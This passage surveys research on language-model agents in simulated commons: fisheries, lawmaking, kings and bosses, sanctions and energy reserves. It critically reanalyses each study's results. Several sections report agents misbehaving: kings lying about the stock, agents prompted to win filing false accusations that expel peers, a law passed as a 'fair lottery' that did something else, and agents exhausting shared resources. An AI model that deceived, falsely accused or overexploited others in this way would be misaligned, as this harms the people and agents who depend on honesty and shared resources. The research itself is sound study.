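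| Steps required before acting | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then act (ReAct) | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Predict the others, then respond | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Reject arbitrary conventions | 10.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Classify the situation (Theory of Scene) | 11.9 | 8.6 | 10.1 |

With the plain prompt, a 2026 model still exhausted the resource, and the river usually collapsed in the first month or two. Qwen3.5 made the opposite mistake to the equal split that emptied lakes in 2024. In the first round in the pasture, ReAct agents worked out that the grass would regrow completely if half of it remained, and some then asked for the entire other half. A single shepherd could safely take that much, but two such requests are enough to strip the pasture.

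The prompt that asks for predictions led to a different error. Agents expected the others to graze heavily and harvested ahead of them. Such expectations were only a possible explanation for the 2024 collapses. Here they appear in the model's output, although the prompt had asked for predictions.

Theory of Scene raised average survival across the three versions from 26.5 percent of the twelve rounds under ReAct to 85.2 percent, a gain of 58.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 53.3 to 63.9). Both classification steps contributed. Survival fell to 58.1 percent without the question about ownership and to 67.9 percent without the question about the type of task.

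Yuan and colleagues deliberately left out the sentence with the safe limit because it would do the agents' reasoning for them. They gave no number in their own prompt, but they did tell agents to divide a contested resource and take only their share. The ReAct agents had missed this step, so the prompt also supplies part of the solution.

Theory of Scene also doesn't prevent every mistake. When the researchers extended the games to 120 rounds, half of the pasture runs with Theory of Scene had ended by round 12 and half of the river runs by round 28. The agents took almost exactly the sustainable half of the resource in ordinary rounds, but then divided all of it among themselves in a single round. If the chance of this slip is the same in every round, it is about 6 percent in the pasture and 2.5 percent on the river. Even at the lower rate, about 95 percent of runs would end within 120 rounds.

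### Told to like or resent each other

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the lake and the monthly discussion but added a few lines to the prompt about how the agents relate to each other. In one version, every pair has an attitude score, where 1 stands for kindness and affection and -1 for hostility and resentment, and the prompt tells agents to consider these scores in all their decisions. Another version describes how far the agents trust each other's statements, and a third describes influence, or how readily they follow each other's proposals.

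The researchers ran each condition five times with each of four models. They combined the usual measures into a score out of 100. Survival time, survival rate and avoiding overuse each count for a quarter of the score, and catch and equality each count for an eighth. The table shows how many points three-agent groups gained when all relations were positive instead of negative.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
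|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81.4 | +80.7 | +82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +68.4 | +39.0 | +78.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +36.8 | +36.5 | +38.1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +24.7 | +50.2 | -21.1 |

For Qwen-3-32B, the confidence intervals for attitude and influence include zero, so the direction of those two effects is uncertain. The other ten intervals lie above zero, though most are wide. GPT-4.1's intervals are less than three points wide, so its five runs in each condition must have gone almost identically. Its hostile groups could have scored at most 20 points. Three agents who split all the fish in the first month would score about 17, so GPT-4.1's agents very probably wiped out the fish right away when they resented each other and sustained the stock when they didn't.

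This is the largest effect of wording on a capable model in any of these experiments, but part of it is obedience to the prompt. An agent that overfishes after being told to consider its resentment in every decision has followed its instructions, and hasn't necessarily misjudged how much fishing the lake can sustain.

When Shen and colleagues told agents that all relations were neutral, the groups scored lower than groups given no such statement in 11 of 12 comparisons. Obedience is a poor explanation for this, because neutral relations give no agent a reason to catch more fish. The extra lines about relationships may have drawn attention away from the stock, but the experiment doesn't test this.

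Positive relations did not reliably help either. In five-agent groups, GPT-4.1 did about as well with them as without any mention of relationships, and the other models' results varied with the details. Llama-3.3-70B gained 41.0 points when the prompt described positive influence along a chain of agents, but only 0.3 points when the same number of ties formed a tree. With five runs per condition and no intervals for these comparisons, some of that gap may be due to chance.

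### Agents with a written strategy

In *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues went further and told agents how to play. Their game is harsher than the fishery. Agents own clean industry, polluting industry and weapons, and they share a biosphere of 2,000 units that pollution and weapons wear down. They can attack neighbours and seize their industry. A run ends when the biosphere is gone, one agent is left, or 100 turns have passed. GPT-4o-mini controlled every agent, and the researchers ran 50 simulations per condition.

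When every agent had the "green" strategy, several agents survived to the end in all 50 runs. When agents had no strategy, several survived in 39 percent of runs, and the rest ended in extinction. Runs almost never ended with several survivors when the researchers mixed seven strategies, some of them aggressive, or only "green" and "killer". The averages and spreads they report are consistent with several agents surviving in two runs with the seven-strategy mix and one run with the two-strategy mix.

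Agents given the green strategy are instructed to build only clean industry and to use it mainly to restore the biosphere. This is close to a winning strategy for the game, so the perfect result mostly shows that GPT-4o-mini followed instructions. The runs without a strategy are better evidence about the model itself, and their outcome depended strongly on how many turns ahead the program forecast the biosphere for the agents, extrapolating from recent turns. The forecast reached 7.2 turns ahead on average in runs where agents survived, compared with 3.4 in runs where they died out.

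Bertolotti and colleagues also attribute survival to sparser links between agents, but the survivors in these runs had slightly more links (3.6 against 2.9). The number of agents, the number of links and the length of the forecast all varied at random from run to run, so the effect of strategy is harder to isolate than in GovSim.

### Hundreds of agents

Adding agents to GovSim makes the task harder because each agent's safe share shrinks. Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents from 5 to 100 while keeping the resource at 100 units, so the safe share fell from 10 units to half a unit. Since agents can take only whole units, half of them would have to take nothing. With 50 agents, runs using the Theory of Scene prompt still lasted more than half of the twelve rounds, while performance under every other prompt had nearly collapsed.

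Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by scaling the harvest to the size of the group. In their experiments, a language model describes a strategy in words and then turns it into program code, which plays all 20 rounds without further input from the model. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for 512 "collective" strategies, meant to serve the group, and 512 "selfish" ones, meant to serve the individual, in each of three games. The players can't communicate, and they learn only how many others held back in the previous round.

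One of the games is a common-pool resource. Each round, a player takes either a small share of the stock or twice as much. If the stock is $S$, its upper limit is $k$ and a fraction $p$ of the players hold back, then $S' = pS/2$ remains after the harvest, and the next round opens with

$$S' + 2S'\left(1 - \frac{S'}{k}\right),$$

or with $k$ if that is less. If everyone holds back, a full stock stays full. If a quarter of the players take the double share in every round, the stock settles at 44 percent of its limit. If a third or more do so, it shrinks towards zero. These proportions are the same for 4 players and for 256.

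The incentives change with group size. In a group of four, a player who takes a double share bears roughly a quarter of the damage to later harvests, but in a group of 64 only a 64th. The strategies also performed differently in larger groups, even without any selection between them. Willis and colleagues measure the total payoff on a scale from 0 percent, the worst possible, to 100 percent, the best. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of collective and selfish ones. In groups of 64, they reached only 50 percent even when every player was collective. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at all group sizes, but when most players used these models' selfish strategies, larger groups did worse.

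The researchers then let strategies compete in a simulated population of 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, either collective or selfish. After every generation, a user compares payoffs with one randomly chosen peer and may copy that peer's choice. The probability of copying rises with the difference in payoff, from 27 to 73 percent. The results below are for the common-pool resource after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs.

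| Group size | Collective users | Payoff (0–100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 91% |
| 64 | 19% | 15% |

Large groups also earned less in the other two games, in which players contribute to a common benefit. The payoff fell from 65 to 4 percent in one and from 57 to 23 percent in the other. Small groups have an advantage under this kind of selection because some of them consist entirely of collective players by chance, which almost never happens in a group of 64. The small groups made up only of collective players earn so much that other users copy them.

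This outcome shows that a population can drift towards collapse even though all three models can write strategies for restraint. It doesn't show that the models are selfish, since the researchers asked for selfish strategies and then rewarded whichever earned the highest payoffs. Willis and colleagues found that the numbers depend on how strongly users favour higher payoffs, but large groups remained riskier.

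### Weak models or fragile wording?

The original fishery, run in English with one model for all agents, no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones very well. The best models in the 2024 study already passed it, and so did DeepSeek-V3. In that one setting, the frequent collapses seem to result from the limitations of weaker models.

However, the story mattered again for Qwen3.5, which lasted four times as long at the lake as on the river with the plain prompt. The lack of discussion can't fully explain its collapses at the lake, because GPT-4o, an older but stronger model, also fished there without discussion in 2024 and lasted all twelve months. The prompts differed, though, so the comparison is loose.

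These results don't establish that wording decides the outcome for every model. Many of the most dramatic prompt changes, such as hostile attitudes or the killer strategy, also changed the agents' assigned goals. The clearest failures under an unchanged goal come from GPT-4o-mini and from Qwen3.5 with its longer reasoning switched off. Willis and colleagues likewise used small, fast versions of newer models at low reasoning effort. The experiments therefore don't show whether a frontier reasoning model of 2026 would still exhaust the lake if it could reason at length.

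Such a model would probably get the division right, since weaker models do when a prompt points them to it. The results from mixed groups are harder to attribute to weak models. Under GovSim's rules, four careful agents can't stop the fifth from taking a first harvest that leaves the lake almost empty, and they can't undo it afterward.

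## Agents that make and enforce their own rules

Agents in GovSim can agree on a limit, but nothing forces them to keep to it. Ostrom objected to the classic models of the commons partly because real fishers can often change the rules they fish under. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents this power in GovSim-SelfGovern, an extended version of the lake simulation. The agents write laws as short programs and vote on them, and the environment carries out every law that passes.

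### How a law comes about

As in GovSim, there are five agents, twelve rounds and a stock that doubles, but here each agent also needs 7 units of fish per round to live. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if those don't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the simulation permanently.

Each round starts with the harvest. The agents then talk, and each may propose a law written as a Python function. A law can cap catches, set penalties, move resources between the agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group. A checking program tests each proposal on a copy of the simulated world. If the law breaks a basic rule, for instance by creating resources out of nothing, the agent that proposed it sees the error and can revise the law up to twice.

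Voters see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, such as the removal of Kate, but not the code. If a majority agrees, the environment runs the law again at the start of every later round until the agents repeal it. Finally, the agents record a memory of the round.

### Enough fish, just enough, and too few

Rehm ran three versions of the lake that differ only in its capacity, the most fish it can hold. In the abundant version, the capacity stays at 100. The agents can take half of that, 50 units, each round and need only 35. In the tight version, the capacity falls by 15 a round until it reaches 65. The agents can then take a total of 420 units over twelve rounds, exactly what five agents need, so they must save some of the early surplus. In the scarce version, the capacity falls to 56 and the total is only 379.5 units. From the fourth round on, the agents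 can take 28 units a round, enough for four of them.

The experiment covers eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, with five runs each, so every row below summarizes 40 runs. Members removed by law do not count as starved, so the first column of results includes groups that survived by expelling members.

| Condition | Twelve rounds, nobody starved | Twelve rounds, at least one agent left | Average number of agents left |
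|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant, no laws | 52.5% | 72.5% | 3.12 |
| Abundant, laws | 75.0% | 85.0% | 3.98 |
| Tight, no laws | 5.0% | 20.0% | 0.53 |
| Tight, laws | 5.0% | 22.5% | 0.62 |
| Scarce, no laws | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.45 |
| Scarce, laws | 2.5% | 25.0% | 0.45 |
| Scarce, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% | 0.82 |
| Scarce, one agent decides alone | 15.0% | 27.5% | 0.47 |
| Scarce, laws and a treasury of 100 units | 27.5% | 32.5% | 1.40 |

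When fish were plentiful, 30 runs avoided starvation with lawmaking, compared with 21 without it. The difference is not significant after Rehm corrects for testing six such comparisons ($p = 0.035$ before, $0.211$ after). Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for much of the gain, going from no successful runs to four out of five. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in every run with or without laws, and Mistral Small 4 did worse when it could pass them.

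Without laws, Mistral Large 3 failed in an unusual way. Its agents never took more than half the lake's capacity in a round, and the lake lasted all twelve rounds in every run, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were alive at the end. The others starved even though the lake could have fed all five, so a limit on catches would not have helped this group.

In the tight and scarce versions, the right to make laws had no measurable effect on survival.

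### Laws written and voted down

Across the three versions, the agents made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531 of them.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the agents' names on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal only under a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm concludes that the agents wrote the laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down. In the scarce version, removing one agent early would have been enough to save the group. But of the 118 laws in that version that named on the ballot the agents to be removed, 91 called for removing two or more at once. Agents named for removal voted yes 6 percent of the time, and agents the law would have spared voted yes only 18 percent of the time.

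Only one of those 91 laws passed. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, Luke, and three of those four voted for it. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code sorted agents by how long they had been active. All five had been active equally long, so the code kept the first agent on the list, John. With John as the sole remaining agent, this was the only one of the 40 runs to reach the end without starvation.

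Voting can't be the whole explanation. When Rehm let one agent enact laws alone, all 32 removal laws took effect, but only 6 of 40 runs succeeded. Three of the eight models wrote no removal laws in this setup. The single agent also passed slightly fewer laws per run than the majority had (3.27 against 3.73).

### Two ways to the same survival rate

Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem for longer before answering, raised the number of successful runs in the scarce version from 1 to 11. All 11 groups had removed members. The agents proposed about as many removal laws as they did without extended reasoning (156 compared with 147) but passed 47 of them instead of 5. GPT-5.4 Nano accounts for 29 of those 47, although it had written none without extended reasoning. But Qwen 3.5 Flash did worse, lasting an average of 2.8 rounds with extended reasoning and 10.4 without it.

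A treasury of 100 units also led to 11 successful runs, but 10 of them kept all five agents. Among runs that lasted twelve rounds, an average of 4.3 agents remained in those with the treasury and 2.2 in those with extended reasoning, a difference that the survival rate alone doesn't show.

Of the 40 runs, 29 failed even though the treasury held more than twice the lake's shortfall of about 40 units. The money had no effect until the agents passed a law to pay it out. GPT-5.4 Nano proposed no valid laws in these runs. Mistral Small 4 passed a law to top up poor agents' accounts, but its code did not subtract the payments from the treasury. The trial run did not reveal the mistake because no account was low enough at the time to qualify for a payment. Afterward, the environment cancelled every payment due under the law.

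Passing a law did not guarantee that it would have any effect. Across all versions, the agents enacted 66 removal laws that depended on a future condition, but a removal followed in only 24 cases. Timing may also matter. In the scarce version, all seven runs with a first removal in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six where it came in the seventh round or later. These numbers are small, and groups that acted early may already have been doing better, as Rehm acknowledges.

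### Voting on one's own removal

Rehm tested what influences such votes by asking the models, outside the simulation, to vote on a single law that would remove one named agent, either the voter or a peer. With no further prompting, the models voted for their own removal in 4 percent of cases when fish were abundant, 8 percent when supplies were tight and 34 percent when they were scarce. They voted to remove a peer half the time on average.

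Under scarcity, adding a note about duty to the community raised agents' acceptance of their own removal to 91 percent, while adding a note about putting their own survival first lowered it to 2.5 percent. The first note also praises removal and promises that sacrifice "will be rewarded at the end of the game", so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit. A note saying that removal requires a proven violation and a prior warning lowered approval of removing a peer by 28 points, but a note saying that the peer would not survive lowered it by only 10.

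The models chose to remove agents more often on these ballots than in the simulation. This may be because the ballot for the scarce lake includes the fact that the lake can support four agents but not five. In the simulation, the agents had to work this out themselves.

In another test, a removal law passed 8.3 percent of the time when it would take effect immediately and the ballot named the victim. It passed 54.7 percent of the time when removal would happen only if the stock fell to 10 units. Two thirds of the voters' written reasons mentioned the removal, so the voters had not overlooked it. Leaving out the name mattered much less than the delay, since an immediate removal without a name still passed only 15 percent of the time.

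Rehm describes these as two forms of the same law, but their conditions differ, so the voters are agreeing to different things. It is easier for them to vote for a rule about an emergency that may never come than to expel someone today.

### A boss or a king

GovSim-SelfGovern gives every agent one vote, whereas *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one agent an advantage and has no laws to restrain it. The design comes from a laboratory experiment that Ostrom and the economists James Cox and James Walker ran with human players. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each can take up to $30 a round, and what is left then doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses.

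In the first game, all four are "citizens" who choose at the same time. In the second, three workers choose first, then a boss with the same $30 limit sees what they took and chooses. In the third, a king also moves last but can take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king first tells the peasants how large the pool is, and he may lie. Borah tested eleven models. For each of the six in the main results, the table shows how many of five runs lasted twelve rounds.

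| Model | Equal citizens | Boss | King | King who announces the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 30) | 27 | 14 | 7 | 4 |

Across all eleven models, survival rates fell by 34.5 percent with a boss, 72.7 percent with a king and 87.3 percent with a king who could lie.

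A boss who takes more than his fair share could explain the drop with a boss, even though he can't take any more than a citizen could. If three workers take their fair share of $15 each and the boss takes $30, the total is $75, which is $15 too much. GPT-4o-mini's bosses took more than a fair share in 90 percent of their decisions, its workers did so in 59 percent, and its citizens never did. The workers first exceeded their share in the second round. By then the pool, and the fair share with it, could already have shrunk, so a worker who repeated an earlier harvest would count as taking too much.

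Greed explains the kings' behaviour poorly. Agents earn a third of a dollar for each dollar they take and a quarter of a dollar for each dollar left in the pool. A king who finds $60 in the pool can take it all and earn $20, but only once. If he leaves it, he earns $15 and the pool is full again in the next round. Even so, GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96 percent of what the peasants had left and ended every run in the first round.

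The agent's title doesn't explain the result either, at least for the two models that Borah tested with neutral labels. GPT-4o-mini still ruined the pool immediately as "Agent D", and GPT-4o still preserved it.

Kings who announced the stock gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and most models understated it. A low figure makes peasants take less, but the king then takes the difference, so the pool does not benefit. Payoffs also became less equal. On a scale where 1 means all four agents earn the same, GPT-4o-mini's groups scored 0.999 as citizens and 0.551 under a lying king, while GPT-4o's scored 0.996 and 0.874.

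Borah calls GPT-4o's kings the most human because they took $17.40 in the first round, close to the $18.16 that human kings took. But the human players had only one round and lost nothing by emptying the pool, while the model had eleven more rounds to come, so the similar amounts are weak evidence of similar behaviour.

### Paying to punish

A group without laws can still restrain its members if some of them will give up some of their own resources to punish others. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with a game called SanctSim, in which agents contribute to a common fund instead of drawing on a shared stock. Nothing in the game can run out, so it tests willingness to cooperate and punish but doesn't directly test collapse.

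Seven agents play 15 rounds without talking to each other. In each round, each agent receives 20 tokens and chooses between two groups, one with sanctions and one without. The program multiplies the tokens contributed in each group by 1.6 and divides the result equally among that group's members. In a group of seven, a contributed token therefore returns only 0.23 tokens to its giver, although the group gains. Members of the group with sanctions can then spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away.

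| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
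| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which all contributed less than the ordinary models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning may undermine cooperation. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, although the highest figure comes from a single run. The reasoning models' record on punishment was also mixed. In three of the five rows, agents chose the group with sanctions less than half the time, but o3-mini at medium effort always chose it, and most reasoning models gave more punishments per reward than the ordinary models did.

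The ordinary models cooperated but hardly punished anyone, and their rewards only moved tokens from one agent to another, so actual penalties can't explain most of their success. The option to punish may have been enough to sustain cooperation, or these models may have contributed even without it.

Extended reasoning helped in Rehm's scarce lake but was associated with lower contributions in SanctSim. The incentives may explain the difference. An agent that calculates its own payoff in SanctSim will find that it gains most by contributing nothing, unless others in its group punish free-riders or reward contributors. At the lake, the same calculation can favour a law that keeps the fish alive, if the agent expects to stay.

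### False accusations

Agents can also use punishment to attack each other. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* using three environments, one of them a fishery with 4 to 20 agents. The lake holds up to 3,000 fish, and each agent can catch up to 100 per round. Agents can report each other for breaking the fishing rules. Under the simplest mechanism, a single report removes the accused agent immediately, without any check. Half the agents follow the rules. The other half were either trained further on harmful material unrelated to fishing, such as bad medical advice, or prompted to win at all costs. All the agents run on Qwen3-Next-80B.

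With the aggressive prompt, the fishery runs ended within three rounds. The prompt did not mention false reports, but the agents filed many of them. The environment enforced the rule against overfishing on every accusation, which soon removed most of the agents, and a run stops when fewer than two remain. Overfishing alone could not have ended the runs this quickly in the smallest groups, because four agents that always caught the maximum would need thirteen harvests to empty the lake.

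Agents with the harmful training filed many false reports in the other two environments, where they competed for customers or attention, but their reports at the lake were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that accurate reporting at the lake was in the agents' own interest, because removing a heavy fisher leaves more fish for everyone else, whereas an advertiser benefits from the removal of any competitor.

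The researchers then tried mechanisms that check reports. A small language model reviews the accused agent's recent actions, and the most elaborate version also keeps a reliability score for each accuser. With $v$ confirmed and $f$ rejected reports, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k(1 + 2 + \dots + f)},$$

where $k$ sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a review. With $k = 3$, one false report halves the score to 1/3 and a second halves it again to 1/6, so the agent soon needs others to back its accusations.

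Ye and Steinhardt measure how well each mechanism removes rule-breakers and spares the rest, on a scale where 1 is no better than chance. Against aggressive agents at the lake, the simplest mechanism scored 0.81, review alone 1.24 and the escalating reliability score 1.91. When the prompt openly told agents to abuse the reports, a harsher rule that removes any agent that files a false report scored highest, at 2.45. The scores depend on which agents each mechanism removed, so they don't show whether the fish lasted longer under the higher-scoring mechanisms.

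## Agents that need energy to keep working

In most of the experiments so far, an agent that ruined the resource lost future income but kept working. In two papers from July 2026, the scarce resource is energy, which agents need to keep working. In one, four agents draw electricity from a shared reserve, which they can drain as a group. In the other, each of five agents has its own energy account and can run short by writing too much, because every token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) uses energy.

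### One reserve for four users

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents each manage the electricity of a user that also generates power. Each user has a daytime surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which the agent can store in the user's own battery or give to a shared reserve. At night the user needs 10 kWh, and the agent can reduce this by up to 3 kWh by switching off some of the demand. The battery covers what it can, and the agent may request the rest from the reserve. If all four agents store their whole surplus and switch nothing off, each is 2.75 kWh short every night, and together they need 11 kWh from the reserve.

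When agents request more energy than the reserve holds, each agent receives the same fraction of its request. The public grid supplies the rest, which the researchers call fallback energy, at a higher cost. An empty reserve therefore makes the service more expensive but doesn't force any agent to stop.

The reserve can hold $K = 60$ kWh and opens with 30. If it holds $S$ at the start of a day, the renewable source adds

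$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right).$$

The reserve's daily gain is largest when it is half full and falls to zero when it is empty or full. With $r = 0.611$, a reserve of 30 kWh gains 9.17 kWh in a day, but a reserve of 5 kWh gains only 2.8 kWh. Heavy use also slightly lowers the reserve's capacity, $K$. There is no cut-off like GovSim's 5 tonnes of fish, but an empty reserve refills only if the agents contribute to it.

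Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied $r$ so that the largest possible daily gain was above, equal to or below the 11 kWh that the agents needed. Each run had four copies of one model and lasted 24 rounds. The agents could not communicate or see each other's choices, and they did not know when the run would end. The researchers ran each of three models ten times in each of six conditions, for a total of 180 runs.

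The table shows the *reserve gap*, which is how far below half full the reserve was at the end of each night, averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half full, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Largest daily gain | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
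| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| 9.17 kWh, more reasoning | 0.463 | 0.102 | 0.581 |

At 9.17 kWh without extra reasoning, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. On average, it first ran out in round 14 for Grok, round 17 for Gemini and round 20 for GPT. In the sixth condition, the reserve refilled faster, but the agents needed 16.2 kWh a night and ran it down even further, with gaps between 0.63 and 0.72.

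The researchers call this over-use self-defeating because the same four agents depend on the reserve later. At 9.17 kWh, between 93 and 99 percent of the fallback energy fell in the second half of the run. Once the reserve was down to half, the agents could have kept it there if each had cut its use by about half a kWh a night, a total of roughly 40 kWh for the group by the end. If they instead take everything they need until the reserve is gone, they are about 110 kWh short over the last eleven rounds.

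The published figures for fallback energy average 17 kWh per run for GPT, 28 for Grok and 40 for Gemini, out of a total demand of 960 kWh. These figures leave out the demand that agents switched off. Grok's agents must have covered most of their later shortage that way, so fallback energy alone understates how much service they lost.

### Greed, miscalculation or poor coordination?

Greed is an unlikely explanation because the rules don't let an agent receive more from the reserve than it needs that night or store reserve energy in its own battery.

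Grok's results suggest a simpler rule, in which every agent stores its whole surplus, never switches anything off and requests exactly what it lacks. Under the published equations, this rule produces reserve gaps of about 0.36 and 0.58 in the two scarce conditions, almost the same as Grok's 0.355 and 0.576. The rule also keeps the reserve above half full when the largest daily gain is 11 kWh or more. An agent that ignored the reserve altogether would therefore pass the two conditions without scarcity, which show only that the prompt doesn't make agents drain the reserve needlessly.

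Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the runs with calculated players that plan ahead but care only about their own service. These players value service $n$ rounds from now at $\gamma^n$ times service today, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.95$ they preserve the reserve in every condition in the table, which suggests that self-interest alone doesn't explain the collapse. At $\gamma = 0.90$ their gaps are 0.356 and 0.582, and the researchers conclude that the models behave like "impatient optimisers". The simple rule produces the same gaps, so the comparison can't distinguish an impatient planner from an agent that doesn't plan.

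The instructions may have caused some of the miscalculation. Agents read that the renewable source brings "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". This is true while the reserve is more than half full, but below half, inflow shrinks as the reserve empties. Agents saw the expected inflow for the current day but had no record of earlier rounds, so they couldn't notice it shrinking. The prompt did include a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone.

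With more reasoning, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, even though its agents still couldn't communicate and their incentives hadn't changed. This also points to poor planning as a cause. More reasoning made no significant difference for GPT or Grok.

The researchers call the result a coordination failure, meaning that independent choices caused harm that the group could have avoided. This describes the outcome well, but they acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern.

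A useful test would be to put one agent in charge of the whole reserve and all four users. If that agent also emptied the reserve, sharing could not be the main cause of the collapse. *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* reports a similar test with 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector. Each had exclusive rights to a simulated fish stock. They still built up 60 percent too much fishing capacity on average and reduced the stock to 15 percent below its best level.

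### Paying for every token

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) runs five agents, each on a different model, for up to 30 simulated days. Each day the agents recommend actions to one another, choose an action and carry it out. The tokens they write at every stage, including their reasoning, use up their energy. An agent whose energy reaches zero becomes inactive, and only a donation from another agent can revive it.

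Agents earn energy by answering multiple-choice exam questions, which the paper calls jobs. There are twelve jobs a day, and an agent can attempt only one. A correct answer earns 200 units of energy for an easy question, 500 for a medium one and 800 for a hard one. Agents who solve the same question split the reward, and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent can also donate energy, or stay idle and lose 10 units plus the energy its tokens use.

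If an agent writes $T$ tokens and its model has $S$ billion parameters, it pays

$$C = 0.015 \cdot T \cdot S^{0.5}.$$

The three smaller models have about 4 billion parameters, so they use 0.03 units of energy per token. The two larger models have 8 and 9 billion parameters and use about 0.042 and 0.045 units per token. All five are small by the standards of 2026.

Each agent was told to maximize either its own energy or the group's total. When the agents competed, the three smaller models stayed active for all 30 days in all five runs. Qwen3-8B was active for 14.0 days on average and Qwen3.5-9B for 5.2.

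### A small energy budget

Hansen and colleagues do not state how much energy agents start with, but the losses of the two larger models suggest roughly 1,500 to 2,000 units. In the competitive runs, Qwen3.5-9B used 451 units a day. Suppose it starts with 1,500 units and each day writes as much as usual and then stays idle, using 461 units. It has 117 units left after the third day and runs out on the fourth.

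The table shows the same calculation for a smaller model, Gemma4-E4B, and for Qwen3.5-9B when model size does not affect the price. Token counts, earnings and the days in the last row are estimates from the published averages.

| | Gemma4-E4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B, same price for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| Energy spent per day | 127 | 451 | 153 |
| Tokens written per day | 4,200 | 10,000 | 10,200 |
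| Energy earned per day | 176 | 171 | 231 |
| Runs out if it only deliberates | day 11 to 15 | day 4 to 5 | day 10 to 13 |

To replace the 451 units of energy it uses each day, Qwen3.5-9B would have to solve a hard question by itself on 56 percent of days. Solving an easy question every day would supply less than half of that energy. Gemma4-E4B could keep running by solving one easy question every two days and drawing a little on its stored energy, but it would need to solve about two every three days to run indefinitely.

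The larger models failed because they spent too much. Qwen3.5-9B earned about as much per day as Gemma4-E4B but spent more than three times as much, partly because its price per token was higher and partly because it wrote more than twice as many tokens.

### Do larger models overspend at any price?

When all models were charged the same amount of energy per token, every agent earned more than it spent on average, and none became inactive. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that larger models spend more than they gain even under equal charges. When agents competed, Qwen3-8B earned 1.74 units for each unit it spent and Qwen3.5-9B earned 1.51. When they worked for the group, the figures were 1.96 and 1.03. The larger models still spent the most and earned the least per unit spent, so the results support the weaker claim that they are less efficient.

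Setting the exponent in the formula to zero removed the price difference between models, but it also cut the price to 0.015 for all of them, half of what the smaller models had paid and a third of what Qwen3.5-9B had paid. The larger models may have survived simply because tokens had become cheaper.

The agents hardly changed how much they wrote when the price per token changed. Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 10,000 tokens a day at both 0.045 and 0.015 per token, and the other four models' output also stayed nearly the same. The prompt included the price, so the agents had the information they needed to save. The comparison covers only five models, with five runs per condition, and both larger models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. But Qwen3.5-4B wrote fewer than half as many tokens as Qwen3.5-9B, so the difference in token use isn't only between model families.

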